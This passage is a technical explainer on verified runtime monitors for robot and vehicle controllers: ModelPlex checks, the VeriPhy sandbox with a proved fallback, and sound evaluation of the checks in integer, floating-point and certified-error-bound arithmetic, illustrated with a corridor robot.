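The ground robot was much harder. Eliminating the quantifiers increased its condition from 513 operators to 10,980 and took 1,142 seconds on a 2.4 GHz laptop-class processor, even after the splitting. Simplifying the result hit a two-minute time limit.

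Mitsch and Platzer also simulated three of the models, usually with 100 runs of 50 cycles each. With exact sensors, the checks classified every step correctly, including steps with motor disturbance. With sensor error, precision for the water tank was 0.94, so 6% of the steps without an alarm should have had one. Recall, the share of harmless steps that pass under the usual definition, was 0.93. For train control, precision was 1 and recall was 0.98. The simulation drew a new, independent error in every step, so these figures give little evidence of how the checks would perform with a sensor that drifts slowly.

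### When a detected violation is still recoverable

Mitsch and Platzer call a program a fallback if the verified controller permits every one of its runs. Suppose a fallback replaces a rejected decision before that decision reaches the motors. By Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper, if J held before and the next motion fits the model, J continues to hold during that motion.

Violations by the physics are different because a motion cannot be undone. No theorem in the paper proves Mitsch and Platzer's claim that the check detects them "at the earliest point in time". Theorem 2 covers three successive states, where the step from the first to the second passes the check and the step from the second to the third fails. It shows that a fallback started in the second state would have preserved J, but the program detects the violation only in the third state.

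When the robot drives at full speed from 60,000 µm toward the approaching obstacle, the alarm comes only after the collision, even with exact sensors. Theorem 2 correctly implies that a stop at 60,000 µm would have been safe in the model, where obstacles stand still, but this does not make the late alarm useful. "Earliest" can only mean the first measurement after the deviation, and with noisy readings the alarm may not come even then, as when the pairwise check raised no alarm for the approaching obstacle. A late alarm is harmless if the prediction monitor had already accepted the decision and the deviation stayed within its bound.

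### Later work on uncertain observations

Much of the later research checks conditions written in temporal logics, which describe how signals change over time, without using a proved model of the physics. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) summarizes the progress on these checks. Older methods compute the margin by which a signal satisfies a condition. This is fast and sound, but sometimes gives no verdict even when the readings determine one. Newer methods always give a verdict in such cases.

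One of these methods, by Finkbeiner and colleagues, splits the sensor error into a constant unknown offset and a varying part. Suppose that 25,000 µm of the corridor robot's 30,000 µm sensor error were a constant offset. The offset cancels out when the program compares two readings, so the tolerance would shrink from 60,000 to 10,000 µm. The approaching obstacle's discrepancy of 22,000 µm would then cause an alarm in the first cycle.

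Other work adds assumptions about the system to make up for missing observations. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes the system with a timed automaton, a finite-state model with clocks, and allows uncertainty in the values and times of observations. In its experiments, the assumptions led to earlier verdicts and made it possible to check conditions on unobservable events.

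*ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) searches at runtime for model parameters that reproduce a recorded trace. It samples the parameters at random, so the model can be a neural network or any other black box whose output changes at a bounded rate. A match proves that the trace is consistent with the model, while a failed search gives only a level of confidence that it is not. A failed search that is wrong causes an unnecessary alarm, which is the acceptable kind of error for a safety check. But ModelGuard tests only whether the model fits the trace, so safety would still need a separate proof about the model.

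The 2018 theorems assume that sensors stay within their specification, and this remains their weak point, particularly if someone deliberately manipulates a sensor. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) studies such attacks in dL. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) presents a logic for determining which conditions a monitor can still judge reliably when the channel that delivers its observations drops or alters messages.

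## Combining the checks with a proved fallback

When the controller monitor rejects a command, the robot still needs a command to carry out. VeriPhy therefore combines the untrusted controller, the two checks and a fallback in one program, called the sandbox, and proves that program safe. The sandbox is a hybrid program, so KeYmaera X can handle this proof too.

### The program for the robot

Bohrer and colleagues give this sandbox for the corridor robot:

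```
1   V := ∗;  ε := ∗;  d := ∗;  t := ∗;          read constants and sensors
2   ?(d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0);                   check the initial assumptions
    (
3     t⁺ := ∗;  v⁺ := ∗;  d⁺ := d;              call the untrusted controller
4     ( ?ctrlMon                                accept its decision
5       ∪  t⁺ := 0;  v⁺ := 0 );                 or take the fallback
6     t := t⁺;  v := v⁺;                        send the speed to the motors
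7     d⁺ := ∗;  t⁺ := ∗;                        measure distance and time
8     ?(0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺));          check the motion
9     d := d⁺;  t := t⁺                         store the measurement
    )∗
```

Here `ctrlMon` is the controller monitor derived earlier, to which VeriPhy adds the condition V ≥ 0:

```
((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)  ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  d⁺ = d  ∧  ε ≥ 0  ∧  V ≥ 0
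```

Lines 1 and 2 run once, and the robot starts only if the assumptions of the safety proof hold. The test checks only signs, so it would accept a mistyped ε of 22 ms. The first cycle would then trigger an alarm, because it takes longer than 22 ms.

In line 3, the arbitrary values for t⁺ and v⁺ stand for whatever the external controller returns. The proof covers every possible value, so the controller may contain bugs or choose at random. The assignment `d⁺ := d` expresses the assumption that the controller cannot change the stored distance.

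Line 6 sends the command to the motors, so a bad proposal has no physical effect before then. Line 7 replaces the model's differential equation with a step that allows any new distance and time, and line 8 applies the plant monitor.

### A fallback that always passes the check

The fallback in line 5 goes to the motors without a test, so someone has to prove beforehand that the controller monitor would accept it. Lemma 3 in the VeriPhy paper states the requirement, with J as the loop invariant:

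```
J  →  [x⁺ := fallback(x)] ctrlMon
```

For the robot, the fallback sets v⁺ and t⁺ to 0, and line 3 has already set d⁺ to d. Putting these values into the controller monitor gives:

```
((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ V) ∨ 0 = 0)  ∧  0 = 0  ∧  d = d  ∧  ε ≥ 0  ∧  V ≥ 0
```

The first bracket is true because 0 = 0. The next two conditions are true because line 2 has checked ε ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0, and the program never changes these constants afterward. The lemma can use these facts only if J includes them, so J becomes d ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0. The distance doesn't matter here, since the robot may stop anywhere.

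A fallback that slows the robot to 100 mm/s, for example, does not satisfy the lemma, because at d = 30,000 µm the invariant holds but the controller monitor accepts only a stop. A fallback that stops the robot without resetting the clock also fails, because it violates the condition t⁺ = 0.

Other systems need the invariant. In the water tank, closing both valves sets the flow to 0, which the check accepts only if 0 ≤ (m − x)/ε. This holds when the level x is at most m, which the invariant guarantees.

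Braking is not always a valid fallback either. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies VeriPhy to a simulated car that steers and accelerates along a series of waypoints. The car is safe if its speed is between a lower limit vl and an upper limit vh whenever it is within a radius r of a waypoint. The fallback is to brake at the maximum rate B.

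Suppose the car drives straight and is faster than vh. With a longest cycle of T, the check accepts full braking if the distance D to the waypoint satisfies:

```
vT − B·T²/2 + ((v − BT)² − vh²)/(2B) + r  ≤  D
```

The terms with T cancel, leaving (v² − vh²)/(2B) + r ≤ D. This inequality is the part of the invariant that guarantees enough room to slow to vh, so the check accepts full braking. The model also requires BT ≤ vh − vl, so one cycle of braking cannot take the car below the lower limit.

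The result can differ when the car's speed is within the limits. With limits of 5 and 7 m/s, a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a cycle of 0.2 s, a car at 5.2 m/s would slow to 4.4 m/s in one cycle. Close to the waypoint, the published condition rejects this braking but accepts holding the speed. A fallback that satisfies Lemma 3 for this model must therefore depend on the speed, or the plan must supply a waypoint with a lower limit.

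### Why the sandbox is safe

Theorem 4 states that every run of the sandbox that starts in a state satisfying the initial assumptions ends in a safe state. It has three ingredients:

- The controller monitor is correct, so it accepts only decisions that `ctrl` permits (Lemma 1).
- The plant monitor is correct, so the invariant holds after an accepted decision and an accepted measurement (Lemma 2).
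- The fallback is correct, so it always passes the controller monitor when the invariant holds (Lemma 3).

The proof is by induction over the cycles. The initial assumptions imply J. If J holds at the start of a cycle, `ctrlMon` is true after lines 4 and 5, because the program has either just tested it or taken the branch where it follows from Lemma 3. The motion then either fails the test in line 8 or preserves J by Lemma 2. Since J implies d ≥ 0, the safety condition holds after every completed cycle.

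For the robot, this theorem would hold even if the controller monitor had no distance test and accepted any speed from 0 to V. Line 8 would still let a run continue only if d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺), which implies d⁺ ≥ 0. A robot that drove at full speed from 10,000 µm would hit the wall and fail the test in line 8. The theorem would not cover that run, because a box formula applies only to runs that pass every test.

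Lemma 1 rules out such a monitor. Together with the safety proof of the model, the lemma ensures that the robot passes the check in line 8 after every accepted decision, provided that the real motion follows the model. An alarm in line 8 then points to the physics, the clock or the sensors rather than an unsafe command.

### A rejected decision and a rejected measurement

The sandbox handles two kinds of failure differently. In one 200 ms cycle, for example, the software proposes full speed too close to the wall. In another, its decision is acceptable, but someone pushes a box 8 mm toward the robot while it drives.

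| Step | Rejected decision | Rejected measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Stored distance d | 50,000 µm | 60,000 µm |
| Proposed speed v⁺ | 250 mm/s | 250 mm/s |
| Controller monitor | reject, 50,000 < 55,000 | accept |
| Speed sent to the motors | 0 | 250 mm/s |
| Distance expected after 200 ms | 50,000 µm | 10,000 µm |
| Distance measured | 50,000 µm | 2,000 µm |
| Required distance v(ε − t⁺) | 0 | 5,000 µm |
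| Plant monitor | accept | reject |
| What follows | next cycle | program leaves the loop |

A rejected decision is a controller violation. The sandbox stops the robot, which would otherwise have reached the wall at the end of the cycle. The invariant still holds, and the untrusted controller may propose another decision in the next cycle. The guarantee holds throughout, even if the controller is wrong every time.

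A rejected measurement is a plant violation. The test in line 8 has no alternative branch because a motion cannot be undone. VeriPhy's program instead leaves the loop and calls a user-supplied function, and any recovery this function attempts is unverified. In the example, the function has 8 ms to stop the robot before contact. Mitsch and Platzer likewise describe a fail-safe action after an unbounded deviation as a best-effort attempt to mitigate the risk.

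The box has stopped moving and the measured distance is still positive, so the robot can recover. An engineer can let the function stop the robot and then run the sandbox again from line 1. If the initial assumptions hold at that point, Theorem 4 applies to the new run. The simulated car brakes after a plant violation and then returns to its normal controller, though Bohrer and colleagues note that the braking lacks the strong guarantee.

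A prediction monitor can extend the guarantee to bounded deviations, but it cannot simply replace `ctrlMon`. Very close to the wall, it rejects even a stop, so Lemma 3 would no longer hold for the robot.

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) aims for a less abrupt response by checking short-term and long-term safety separately. The monitor tolerates a temporary loss of long-term safety as long as the vehicle remains safe in the short term, while a fallback that plans ahead with a model of the vehicle steers it back to long-term safety. According to the project summary *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work also used constructive hybrid games to make verified execution more robust and to support more kinds of models.

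### Why the proof leaves the choice open

An ordinary program would use the fallback only if the check failed. As a hybrid program, this would be:

```
?ctrlMon   ∪   ( ?¬ctrlMon;  t⁺ := 0;  v⁺ := 0 )
```

The sandbox omits the test `?¬ctrlMon`, so the fallback is available in every cycle, even when the controller's proposal is acceptable. Theorem 4 also covers the runs this adds. The proof is no harder, because Lemma 3 does not assume that the check has failed.

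Programmers can therefore have the program take the fallback for any reason without a new proof. VeriPhy relies on this when its machine arithmetic cannot determine whether the check is true. An engineer could also trigger the fallback when the battery runs low, when an operator presses a button, or when a separate, more sensitive model monitor detects an approaching obstacle. But the program may use the controller's proposal only if the check is definitely true.

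An implementation that always took the fallback would also satisfy Theorem 4, but its robot would never move. Safety proofs do not rule this out, so Bohrer and colleagues also prove liveness for the car, meaning that it can reach its goal. At any point in a drive, if the car is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it there within the speed limits. In the proof, the car accelerates if it is too slow, brakes if it is too fast and otherwise holds its speed. The theorem shows that the control envelope allows the car to reach the waypoint under these conditions, but a poor controller may still never choose the right accelerations.

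### Faults that defeat the sandbox

The hardware may not carry out the fallback. The sensed distance includes a margin for stopping from top speed, but that margin could be too small on a slippery floor.

If the motors do not respond to the command, the plant monitor detects the failure too late. Suppose the sandbox commands a stop 50,000 µm from the wall, but the robot keeps driving at 250 mm/s. After 180 ms, the measured distance is 5,000 µm. Line 8 uses the commanded speed, which is 0, so it requires only d⁺ ≥ 0 and accepts the measurement. The robot hits the wall 20 ms later. The exact model monitor would have rejected the measurement, because a stopped robot should still be 50,000 µm from the wall.

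**A cycle may take too long.** The model assumes the controller computes instantly, but the real sandbox calls it and waits. Suppose the robot decides at 55,000 µm to drive at 250 mm/s and measures 5,000 µm after 200 ms. Line 8 accepts this, since the robot has exactly enough room for the remaining 20 ms. If the controller then takes 30 ms to answer, the robot would cover 7,500 µm in that time, so it hits the wall before the fallback can reach the motors.

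The limit ε therefore has to cover the time from one command to the next, although line 8 reads the clock before the controller runs. Engineers can reserve 10 ms for the computation by changing the test to t⁺ ≤ ε − 10 and choosing ε large enough for normal cycles to pass. They also need to enforce that 10 ms limit. Sha's sorting example runs the untrusted program under a timer, but the sandbox has none. The function that calls the controller could add one and return a stop command when the time is up.

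**The controller might write to the sandbox's memory.** Bohrer and colleagues list memory isolation among their assumptions. If a faulty controller changes the stored distance from 6,000 to 300,000 µm, the check accepts full speed and the robot reaches the wall after 24 ms. The condition d⁺ = d does not help if the controller has overwritten both values. Running the controller as a separate process that can only return numbers prevents this, as long as the operating system isolates the processes.

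## Evaluating the checks in machine arithmetic without losing soundness

The checks derived so far are formulas over real numbers, and a processor can only approximate those. Suppose the robot's software measures the length of a cycle by subtracting two timestamps, and stores each timestamp in milliseconds since startup as a 32-bit floating-point number. Such a number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2 to the power of 24, it can represent only even integers. After five hours of operation this happens:

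| | Exact value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the cycle (ms) | 18,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| End of the cycle (ms) | 18,000,221 | 18,000,220 |
| Length t⁺ (ms) | 221 | 220 |
| t⁺ ≤ ε, with ε = 220 | false | true |

The model excludes this cycle, but the program accepts it, so the safety proof no longer covers the run. One millisecond does little harm, since the robot travels only 250 µm in that time.

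Overflow can cause much larger errors. A car with braking rate B can stop within the distance d if v² ≤ 2Bd. At 50 m/s and a braking rate of 6 m/s², it needs 208 m. In millimeters and seconds, v² is 2,500,000,000, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, so ordinary machine arithmetic wraps it around to −1,794,967,296. That is less than 2Bd, so the program would let the car drive on even with an obstacle 10 m ahead.

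As in the derivation of the checks, the dangerous error is accepting a command that the exact formula rejects.

### Intervals of 32-bit integers

VeriPhy keeps the formulas unchanged but has the program evaluate them under an interval semantics. Every variable holds a pair [l, u] of 32-bit integers, which are lower and upper bounds for its real value. Bohrer and colleagues chose integers because practically all hardware supports them, embedded software already uses them for their predictability, and they keep the soundness proof simple.

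Two special integers at the ends of the range stand for −∞ and +∞. An upper bound of +∞ means that nothing is known about how large the number is. A lower bound of +∞ means that the number is at or beyond the top of the range. The definition of addition is:

```
trunc(w)    =  max(−∞, min(+∞, w))

up(a, b)    =  max(a, b)       if max(a, b) is −∞ or +∞
               trunc(a + b)    otherwise

down(a, b)  =  min(a, b)       if min(a, b) is −∞ or +∞
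               trunc(a + b)    otherwise

[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂]  =  [ down(l₁, l₂),  up(u₁, u₂) ]
```

The program computes a + b in 64 bits, which can hold the sum of any two 32-bit integers, and then tests whether the result is in the 32-bit range. If it is not, `trunc` replaces it with an infinity. Integer sums and products that stay in the range are exact, so the bounds of a result differ only if the inputs were already uncertain or an operation overflowed.

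VeriPhy's terms contain addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no division. An engineer can rewrite a check like the water tank's f ≤ (m − x)/ε as f·ε ≤ m − x.

The choice of units determines the precision. In tenths of a second, ε is 2.2, which is not an integer, so the robot's program would have to store the interval [2, 3]. At a top speed of 25 cm/s, εV is then between 50 and 75 mm, and the robot may drive only at distances of at least 75 mm instead of 55 mm. Using milliseconds and micrometers avoids this loss.

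### True, false and unknown

A comparison of two intervals has three possible results:

```
[l₁, u₁] < [l₂, u₂]   is   true       if u₁ < l₂
                           false      if l₁ ≥ u₂
                           unknown    otherwise
```

A ≤ comparison is true if u₁ ≤ l₂ and false if l₁ > u₂. Infinities need an exception, which the published rules do not state explicitly. Suppose the car at 50 m/s is 190 m from the obstacle. Then v² is 2,500,000,000 and 2Bd is 2,280,000,000, so v² ≤ 2Bd is false. Both numbers are too large for 32 bits and become +∞. If the program treated +∞ ≤ +∞ as true, it would accept a car that cannot stop in time, so the result must be unknown.

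The truth values combine as follows, in either order:

| A | B | A ∧ B | A ∨ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

When one part of a formula is unknown, the whole formula is unknown only if the other part does not determine its truth value. In a program, a test `?Q` lets a run continue only if Q is definitely true.

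Interval evaluation can also lose information that the formula contains. If x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 1], then x + y lies in [1, 3]. The comparison x < x + y is correctly evaluated as unknown, because it is true for y = 1 and false for y = 0. But x ≤ x + y is true for every y in [0, 1], and Bohrer and colleagues list it as true. The rules above still return unknown, because the upper bound of x is 2 and the lower bound of x + y is 1. The evaluation ignores that x is the same number on both sides. Simplifying the formula to y ≥ 0 before the robot runs avoids the problem.

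### The soundness theorems

Three theorems connect the intervals to the real numbers. KeYmaera X proves formulas of dL, but these theorems are about what the formulas mean, so Bohrer and colleagues proved them in Isabelle/HOL. In each theorem, the real state lies within the interval state, meaning that every variable's real value lies between its two bounds.

- **Theorem 6, for terms:** the real value of a term lies in the interval that the program computes for it.
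- **Theorem 7, for formulas:** if the interval result is true, the formula is true in the real state. If the interval result is false, the formula is false there. If the result is unknown, nothing follows.
- **Theorem 8, for programs:** if a program has a run from one interval state to another, it also has a run from the real state to some real state within the final intervals.

The proof of Theorem 6 works through a term piece by piece. For addition, suppose that a is an upper bound for the real number r₁ and b is one for r₂. The claim is that `up(a, b)` is an upper bound for r₁ + r₂. There are three cases:

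1. One of the bounds is +∞. The result is then +∞, which is an upper bound for every number.
2. Both bounds are −∞. Then r₁ and r₂ both lie at or below the bottom of the range. The bottom is negative, so their sum lies there too, and the result −∞ is correct.
3. In all other cases r₁ + r₂ ≤ a + b, and the 64-bit sum a + b is exact. If it fits into the range, it is the result. If it is too large, the result is +∞, which is always correct. If it is too small, the result is −∞, and this is correct because r₁ + r₂ is at most a + b and hence also below the range.

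The argument for the lower bound is symmetric. Isabelle's existing arithmetic libraries lacked these facts about rounding, so the researchers had to prove them first. The comparison in Theorem 7 then takes one line, because u₁ < l₂ implies r₁ ≤ u₁ < l₂ ≤ r₂.

Corollary 9 combines these results with the sandbox's safety theorem. It assumes that the sensors' intervals contain the true values and that the initial conditions are definitely true. If the sandbox then runs under the interval semantics, its final intervals contain a safe real state.

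This claim guarantees only that such a state exists within the intervals, and the robot may be in a different one. Theorem 7 resolves this problem for the corridor robot, because the loop continues only if the plant monitor is definitely true, meaning that it is true for every distance in the interval, including the real one.

### The robot's check with a 3 cm sensor error

Suppose the program stores each distance reading with the sensor's error, so that a reading of 80,000 µm becomes the interval [50,000, 110,000]. The controller monitor allows driving if d ≥ εV, which is 55,000 µm. The table shows the result for a proposed speed of 240 mm/s, leaving aside for now the condition d⁺ = d:

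| Reading (µm) | Interval for d | d ≥ 55,000 | (d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0 | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | [−10,000, 50,000] | false | false | stop |
| 30,000 | [0, 60,000] | unknown | unknown | stop |
| 80,000 | [50,000, 110,000] | unknown | unknown | stop |
| 85,000 | [55,000, 115,000] | true | true | 240 mm/s |

At a reading of 80,000 µm, the robot may be 50,000 µm from the wall, where the model forbids driving, or 100,000 µm away, where the model permits it. The program cannot distinguish these two cases, so it takes the fallback, which the sandbox allows in any cycle.

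Under these truth tables, a formula can be true or false even when one of its comparisons is unknown. If the software proposes a stop at 80,000 µm, the right side of the "or" is true, so the formula is true even though d ≥ 55,000 is unknown. If it proposes 260 mm/s, the speed condition is false, so the formula is false.

The 85,000 µm threshold is also the one required for the model with a noisy sensor. In the controller monitor, the unknown result therefore reduces the corridor by 3 cm.

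### An equality that is never true

The full controller monitor also contains d⁺ = d, which prevents the control software from overwriting the stored distance. Suppose the reading is 300,000 µm, so that d and d⁺ both hold the interval [270,000, 330,000]. These intervals include a real state with d = 280,000 and d⁺ = 320,000, where the equality is false, so by Theorem 7 it can't evaluate to true. It can't evaluate to false either, because the two numbers may be equal. The result is therefore unknown, and joining an unknown condition to any other with "and" never gives true.

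The monitor would then reject every command at every distance, and the robot would never move. In general, an equality between two intervals can be true only if both consist of the same single number.

VeriPhy's program avoids this by storing each reading as a single point, such as [300,000, 300,000]. Bohrer and colleagues remark that wider intervals could "in principle" represent sensor uncertainty, but for this monitor someone would first have to deal with the equality. There are two ways:

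- The sandbox itself sets d⁺ to d before it evaluates the monitor. An engineer can prove in KeYmaera X that the condition always holds at that point, and remove it from the formula that the program evaluates.
- The reading stays a single point and the error moves into the formula. The checks for noisy sensors from the previous sections compare d̂ with εV + Δ, so the equality becomes d̂⁺ = d̂, a comparison of two integers.

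With single points, the real robot almost never produces an unknown result. All its constants are whole numbers, sums and products of single points are single points, and comparing two points gives true or false. Only an overflow could change this, and the largest distance in the experiments, 750,000 µm (0.75 m), is far below the limit of about 2.1 km. However, Corollary 9 then assumes exact sensing, which a sensor with an error of 3 cm does not provide. The second method restores the margin for sensor error.

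### What "unknown" costs after a motion

An unknown result in the controller monitor makes the robot stop once. The program treats an unknown result in the plant monitor as a violation and leaves the control loop.

With intervals of ±3 cm, this would happen often. Suppose the robot reads 85,000 µm, which is also its true distance, and drives at 250 mm/s for 200 ms, which leaves it 35,000 µm from the wall. The plant monitor requires d⁺ ≥ 250 · 20 = 5,000 µm. If the new reading is accurate, the interval is [5,000, 65,000] and the monitor is only just true. If the reading is 34,000 µm, the interval is [4,000, 64,000] and the result is unknown, so a sensor error of 1 mm ends the run even though the robot was never in danger.

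A parked robot has the same problem. At speed 0 the monitor requires d⁺ ≥ 0, so any reading below 30,000 µm gives an unknown result. A robot that stands 35,000 µm from the wall leaves its loop as soon as a reading is more than 5,000 µm too low.

The untrusted controller can avoid these alarms by stopping earlier. The first reading may be too high by Δ, the second too low by Δ, and the interval reaches down by another Δ. If the robot drives at full speed only from a reading of

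```
εV + 3Δ  =  55,000 + 90,000  =  145,000 µm
```

the plant monitor is true after every cycle that fits the model. The robot also comes to rest at least 60,000 µm from the wall, where no reading falls below 30,000. Since the untrusted controller may choose any speed the monitor accepts, this change needs no proof. But the robot now stops at 14.5 cm instead of 5.5 cm.

### Intervals of floating-point numbers

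In their 2016 article, Mitsch and Platzer suggest evaluating ModelPlex checks using intervals with floating-point bounds. They rule out plain floating-point evaluation because of rounding errors, and they warn that exact fractions can require a lot of computation because their numerators and denominators grow. With intervals, the program accepts x ≤ m if the upper bound of x is at most the lower bound of m. The resulting formula implies the original one, so the program accepts nothing that the exact check rejects.

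They make this point in a remark, without a machine-checked proof like that of Theorem 7. According to Bohrer and colleagues, High-Assurance SPIRAL, another tool chain that turns ModelPlex checks into machine code, does not prove the step from real numbers to intervals either.

Such a proof would need interval operators that are themselves correct. A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and the processor can round each result down or up to the nearest such number. Addition only requires rounding the sum of the lower bounds down and the sum of the upper bounds up. Multiplication is harder because the signs matter. For example, the smallest product of [−2, 3] and [4, 5] is −2 · 5, a lower bound times an upper bound. In general, the bounds of the result are the smallest and largest of the four products of the intervals' endpoints.

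Libraries avoid computing all four endpoint products by distinguishing cases, and a programmer can easily get one of them wrong. Special values add more cases, since ∞ − ∞ and 0 · ∞ give "not a number". Ishii and Yabu (2020), in *Computer-Assisted Verification of Four Interval Arithmetic Operators*, started from the code of an existing library, kv. They proved that, for 64-bit floating-point numbers, the result is a valid interval, that it contains every possible real result, and that no smaller floating-point interval could be guaranteed to do so. For division, they also proved that the code detects when the divisor interval contains zero.

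Most of the proof is automatic. The platform Why3 turns the annotated code into logical conditions, and the solver Alt-Ergo proves them with the help of additional lemmas, some of which needed the proof assistant Coq:

| Operator | Branches in the code | Additional lemmas | Shortest proof time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 24.7 |
| Subtraction | 1 | 2 | 47.0 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 6 | 140 |
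| Division | 7 | 13 | 578 |

The lemmas for division include the four that multiplication needed from Coq. Another 33 lemmas describe floating-point numbers and intervals in general. The proof also revealed that the original library code returned too wide an interval when multiplying [0, 0] by an unbounded interval, giving all real numbers instead of [0, 0].

Ishii and Yabu verify the four operators in isolation. A dL monitor also needs comparisons, "and", "or" and a theorem that links the result to the formula's meaning over the real numbers, as Theorems 6 and 7 do for integers. The extracted program is in OCaml, and its rounding functions are C code that the proof assumes to be correct.

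For the corridor robot, the unknown region would be negligible. If the program uses meters and seconds, it stores the constant 0.22 as an interval, because 0.22 has no exact binary representation. The resulting uncertainty in εV is about 10⁻¹⁷ m, much smaller than an atom.

### One error margin computed in advance

Evaluating two bounds for every intermediate result takes at least twice as much arithmetic as a single evaluation. The alternative is to compute in advance how far the rounded result can be from the exact one. Suppose the condition is g ≥ 0 and the program computes a rounded value g̃ that never differs from g by more than E. The program then tests g̃ ≥ E, which implies g ≥ g̃ − E ≥ 0.

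The hard part is finding a trustworthy E. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (Becker, Zyuzin and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for this called FloVer. An unverified analysis program produces an error bound and a certificate that lists the expression, the permitted range of each input, the number formats, and a range and an error for every intermediate result. FloVer recomputes the steps and accepts the certificate only if each bound is large enough.

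For an addition, the error of the result is at most the sum of three parts: the error of each operand and the new rounding error. For floating-point numbers, the new error is at most the size of the result times a constant, about 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁶ for 64 bits. The robot's condition is d − εV ≥ 0. For distances up to 2 m, the parts are:

| Source of error | Bound (m) |
|---|---|
| Storing d | 2.2 · 10⁻¹⁶ |
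| Storing ε and computing εV | 0.1 · 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Rounding the difference | 2.2 · 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Total E | about 5 · 10⁻¹⁶ |

An engineer could use a margin of 1 µm, about two billion times larger than necessary, with no noticeable effect on the robot.

If FloVer accepts a certificate, its soundness theorem guarantees that the exact and the rounded evaluation both produce a value, and that the two differ by no more than the certified bound. A second theorem extends this to the bit-level IEEE 754 standard for 64-bit floating-point numbers, provided that no intermediate result is so close to zero that it loses significant digits. FloVer also handles fixed-point numbers, which many small processors use. In tests, FloVer rejected certificates from the analysis program Daisy and so exposed a bug. Daisy had checked that the exact divisor could not be zero, but had not checked the rounded one.

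Checking is fast if the checker runs as compiled code. For the largest benchmark, with 269 arithmetic operations, checking took 17,429 seconds (almost five hours) in HOL4, but 1.1 seconds with the checker that CakeML had compiled from the HOL4 definitions.

Becker and colleagues tested FloVer on arithmetic from controllers and scientific programs, not on dL monitors. FloVer does not support conditionals, but a monitor's arithmetic doesn't need them, because each comparison can get its own certificate and margin. If the formula has no negations, making every comparison stricter makes the whole formula stricter. However, a margin can't make an equality such as d⁺ = d stricter; it can only loosen it.

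The margin is valid only within the ranges covered by the certificate. If the certificate covers distances up to 2 m, the program must also test that d is at most 2 m. Interval arithmetic does not need this test, because it computes its bounds from the current values.

### Sine, cosine and other functions

Some checks need more than sums and products. If the robot approaches a wall at an angle θ, its distance to the wall shrinks at the rate v · sin θ, and the check becomes d ≥ εV · sin θ. Processors cannot, in general, compute the sine exactly, so programs use a polynomial such as θ − θ³/6, which is below the true sine by at most 0.00027 for angles from 0 to 0.5 radians.

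At θ = 0.5, the exact threshold is 26,368 µm, but the polynomial gives 26,354 µm. At a distance of 26,360 µm, the program would accept full speed even though the exact formula rejects it. Adding 55,000 · 0.00027, or about 15 µm, to the threshold makes the check sound, as long as the bound of 0.00027 is correct.

Becker, Darulova and colleagues (2022), in *Dandelion*, present a checker for such bounds, verified in HOL4. It covers sine, cosine, the exponential function, the natural logarithm and the arctangent. The soundness theorem, Theorem 9, states that if Dandelion accepts a function f, a polynomial p, an interval and an error ε, then |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the interval. (This ε is an error bound and has nothing to do with the robot's cycle time.)

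Dandelion first replaces f with q, a truncated Taylor series that is very accurate and whose error is known. It then has to bound the polynomial q − p, which is largest either at an end of the interval or where its derivative is zero. An unverified program estimates where these zeros are. Sturm's theorem gives their exact number, so Dandelion can verify that none are missing. Finally, it bounds q − p at these points and at the ends.

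Exact fractions were as slow to compute with as Mitsch and Platzer had feared. Inside HOL4, they grew so large in this computation that a single multiplication could take six hours. Becker and colleagues therefore compiled the second phase with CakeML, and a certificate now takes less than six minutes on average. In their comparison on 90 certificates, Dandelion confirmed 71, including 27 of 31 for sine and 25 of 28 for cosine, but none of the 8 for logarithms. The prover MetiTarski confirmed 67, and CoqInterval, which uses interval arithmetic in Coq, confirmed 87 and was much faster.

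Dandelion bounds only the difference between the function and the polynomial. Evaluating the polynomial also causes rounding errors, which FloVer can bound, and the margin has to cover both. The Dandelion experiments use numerical programs rather than dL monitors. Since both checkers and the second half of VeriPhy are in HOL4, someone could combine their theorems there, but the interval semantics would first need a rule for sine.

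### Choosing a number format

| | Integer intervals | Floating-point intervals | One error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | one unit, which the engineer chooses, up to 2,147,483,647 units | about 16 significant digits | about 16 significant digits |
| Work per cycle | two bounds per operation and an overflow test | two bounds per operation and control of the rounding direction | one ordinary evaluation |
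| Unnecessary rejections | after an overflow, or if constants are not whole numbers | only in the last digits | within the worst-case margin for the whole input range |
| Known input ranges | not needed | not needed | needed, and tested at runtime |
| Proof | a few cases for addition, once for all monitors | 52 lemmas for the four operators | a verified checker and a certificate for each comparison |
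| Machine-checked link to dL | yes, in VeriPhy | not from these operators | not from FloVer |

For the corridor robot, integer intervals are the best choice. All its constants are whole numbers in the right units, the values stay small, and VeriPhy already supplies the proof. The extra digits of floating-point numbers would be useless because the sensor has an error of 3 cm.

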